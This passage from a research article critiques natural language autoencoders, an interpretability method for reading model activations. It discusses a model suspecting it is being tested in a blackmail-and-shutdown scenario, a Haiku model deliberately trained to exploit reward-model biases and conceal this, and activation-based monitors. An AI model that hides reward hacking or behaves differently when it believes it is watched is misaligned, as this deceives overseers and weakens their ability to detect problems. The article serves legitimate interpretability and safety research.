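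Some of the descriptions that counted as aware also support this reading. Two of them, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", name a question format. A chemistry student could recognize a GPQA-style question without believing that anyone was testing them. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing tests. The verbalizer correctly identified their subject, but the model was not being tested.

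The phrase "designed to manipulate me" is harder to explain as formatting, because it includes a motive and a target. But the verbalizer could have added these. As a copy of Opus, it might recognize a typical safety test from an activation that represents only an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than the activation contains, but they think this is less likely than when a model reads the whole transcript, because a single activation gives the verbalizer less information.

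Counting a transcript as aware after one positive description in 50 also makes rare mistakes important. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent.

The rate for coding sessions suggests that mistakes are about this rare in ordinary work, but they could be more common in text that looks like an exam. The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

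Researchers could separate a belief that Opus is being tested from the format of the prompt by giving Opus a benchmark-style question from a student who needs help with homework, and an ordinary-looking conversation that follows a notice that it is a test. If the verbalizer mentioned testing mainly in the first case, it would be better to describe the activations as representing the format than as representing the belief.

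The researchers also tested the wording of the verbalizer's descriptions by editing it. The model had to name an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's belief about the reward, while Šekrst and Geld note that a change in how the model represents its instructions would have the same effect.

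The same procedure could compare "the model believes this is a test" with "this text looks like a test". If the reconstructor turned both into nearly the same vector, the NLA could not distinguish them, and the choice between them would only reflect which wording the verbalizer tends to produce.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the public announcement of the method, is less cautious than the paper and introduces the work under the heading "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof that nothing is wrong.

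### An audit with a known answer

One NLA experiment had a known right answer. The researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. In typical successful runs, the verbalizer's descriptions connected a chocolate recipe with "known reward model biases". SAE features didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not their common cause.

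This is strong evidence that NLAs are useful for finding hidden causes, but it is less clear that the information came from the activations. The researchers built the NLA from the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. The verbalizer could have detected "chocolate in a recipe" in the activation and supplied the rest from its weights. Giving it activations from a normal Haiku writing a chocolate recipe would test this. If the descriptions still mentioned reward model biases, that information would be coming from the verbalizer.

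The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model included the cause, but those from NLAs trained about two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. Most of Anthropic's other NLA results come from that later position, so a description that leaves out a motive is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Invented details

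NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about people, places or other named things and 24 percent of claims about finer details.

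Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify the false claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the text rather than on whether it is true.

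The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes, looking for repetition across tokens (as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview), and confirming important findings with another method. They warn that they could check claims about the text but not about what the model is doing with it.

The first two recommendations help with invented names and quotations, but much less with psychological overstatement. The descriptions "the word 'worried'" and "anxiety" share a theme, so a reader looking for themes can't choose between them. A verbalizer that habitually writes "anxiety" will also repeat it at every token where the subject comes up, and the repetition would make the claim look more reliable.

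Longer training doesn't seem to reduce false claims, whose rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models made descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but added more unsupported details. The researchers limited these details by training for descriptions that distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, instead of descriptions that reconstruct a single activation.

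In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in ways that reduced false claims and let the method use several layers and tokens at once. They tested whether NLAs could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but long training made it worse on some.

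Even a description that is faithful to an activation could be wrong about the model's motive. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a faithful claim as one that is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out whether the claim describes the model's later computation. "This text looks like a test" could meet that standard, but "The model declined to blackmail Kyle because it suspected a test" would need separate evidence, because it is a claim about what the model did with the information.

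### Comparing labels from NLAs and from passages

NLA descriptions can also be used to write feature labels. The 2026 experiment on 40 Gemma features, mentioned earlier for its literal labels, compared those labels with ones the same explainer wrote from NLA descriptions. The descriptions covered the activations at the token where the feature was most active in each of its top five passages. A newer Claude model then scored both sets of labels with detection and fuzzing.

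Both sets scored close to 50 percent on both tests, no better than guessing. The tests used 20 examples for each of the 40 labels, which was enough to easily detect an average near the 75 percent that Paulo and colleagues reported for typical labels.

The scores are too low to show which method is better, and the choice of test passages probably explains much of this failure. The scorer had to recognize each feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest passages, which often had little in common with the first five. One feature's top three passages were about selling products on the website Redbubble. The passage-based label mentioned the word "Redbubble", and the NLA-based label described guides to selling things online. The fourth passage resembled a honey shop's FAQ, which fits the NLA-based label better. Neither label fitted the seventh, a software release note, or the eighth, which was about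 an Indian bandit.

Labels from NLA descriptions tended to be about structure, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion" and "opening delimiters". This closely resembles the vocabulary of the warm start, in which Claude read cut-off texts and described what had to come next. The resemblance suggests that NLAs keep vocabulary from the warm start, but for ordinary features this vocabulary is mostly syntactic. The examples show no sign of a general preference for psychological words.

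### What Anthropic uses these tools for

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

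Translating activations into text has become central to this work, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Some loose wording is acceptable when descriptions are used for monitoring. A researcher would probably pull the same transcript for review whether the description read "the model believes this is a test" or "this text looks like a test". Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. For that purpose, the two descriptions could lead to different conclusions about why the model acted as it did.
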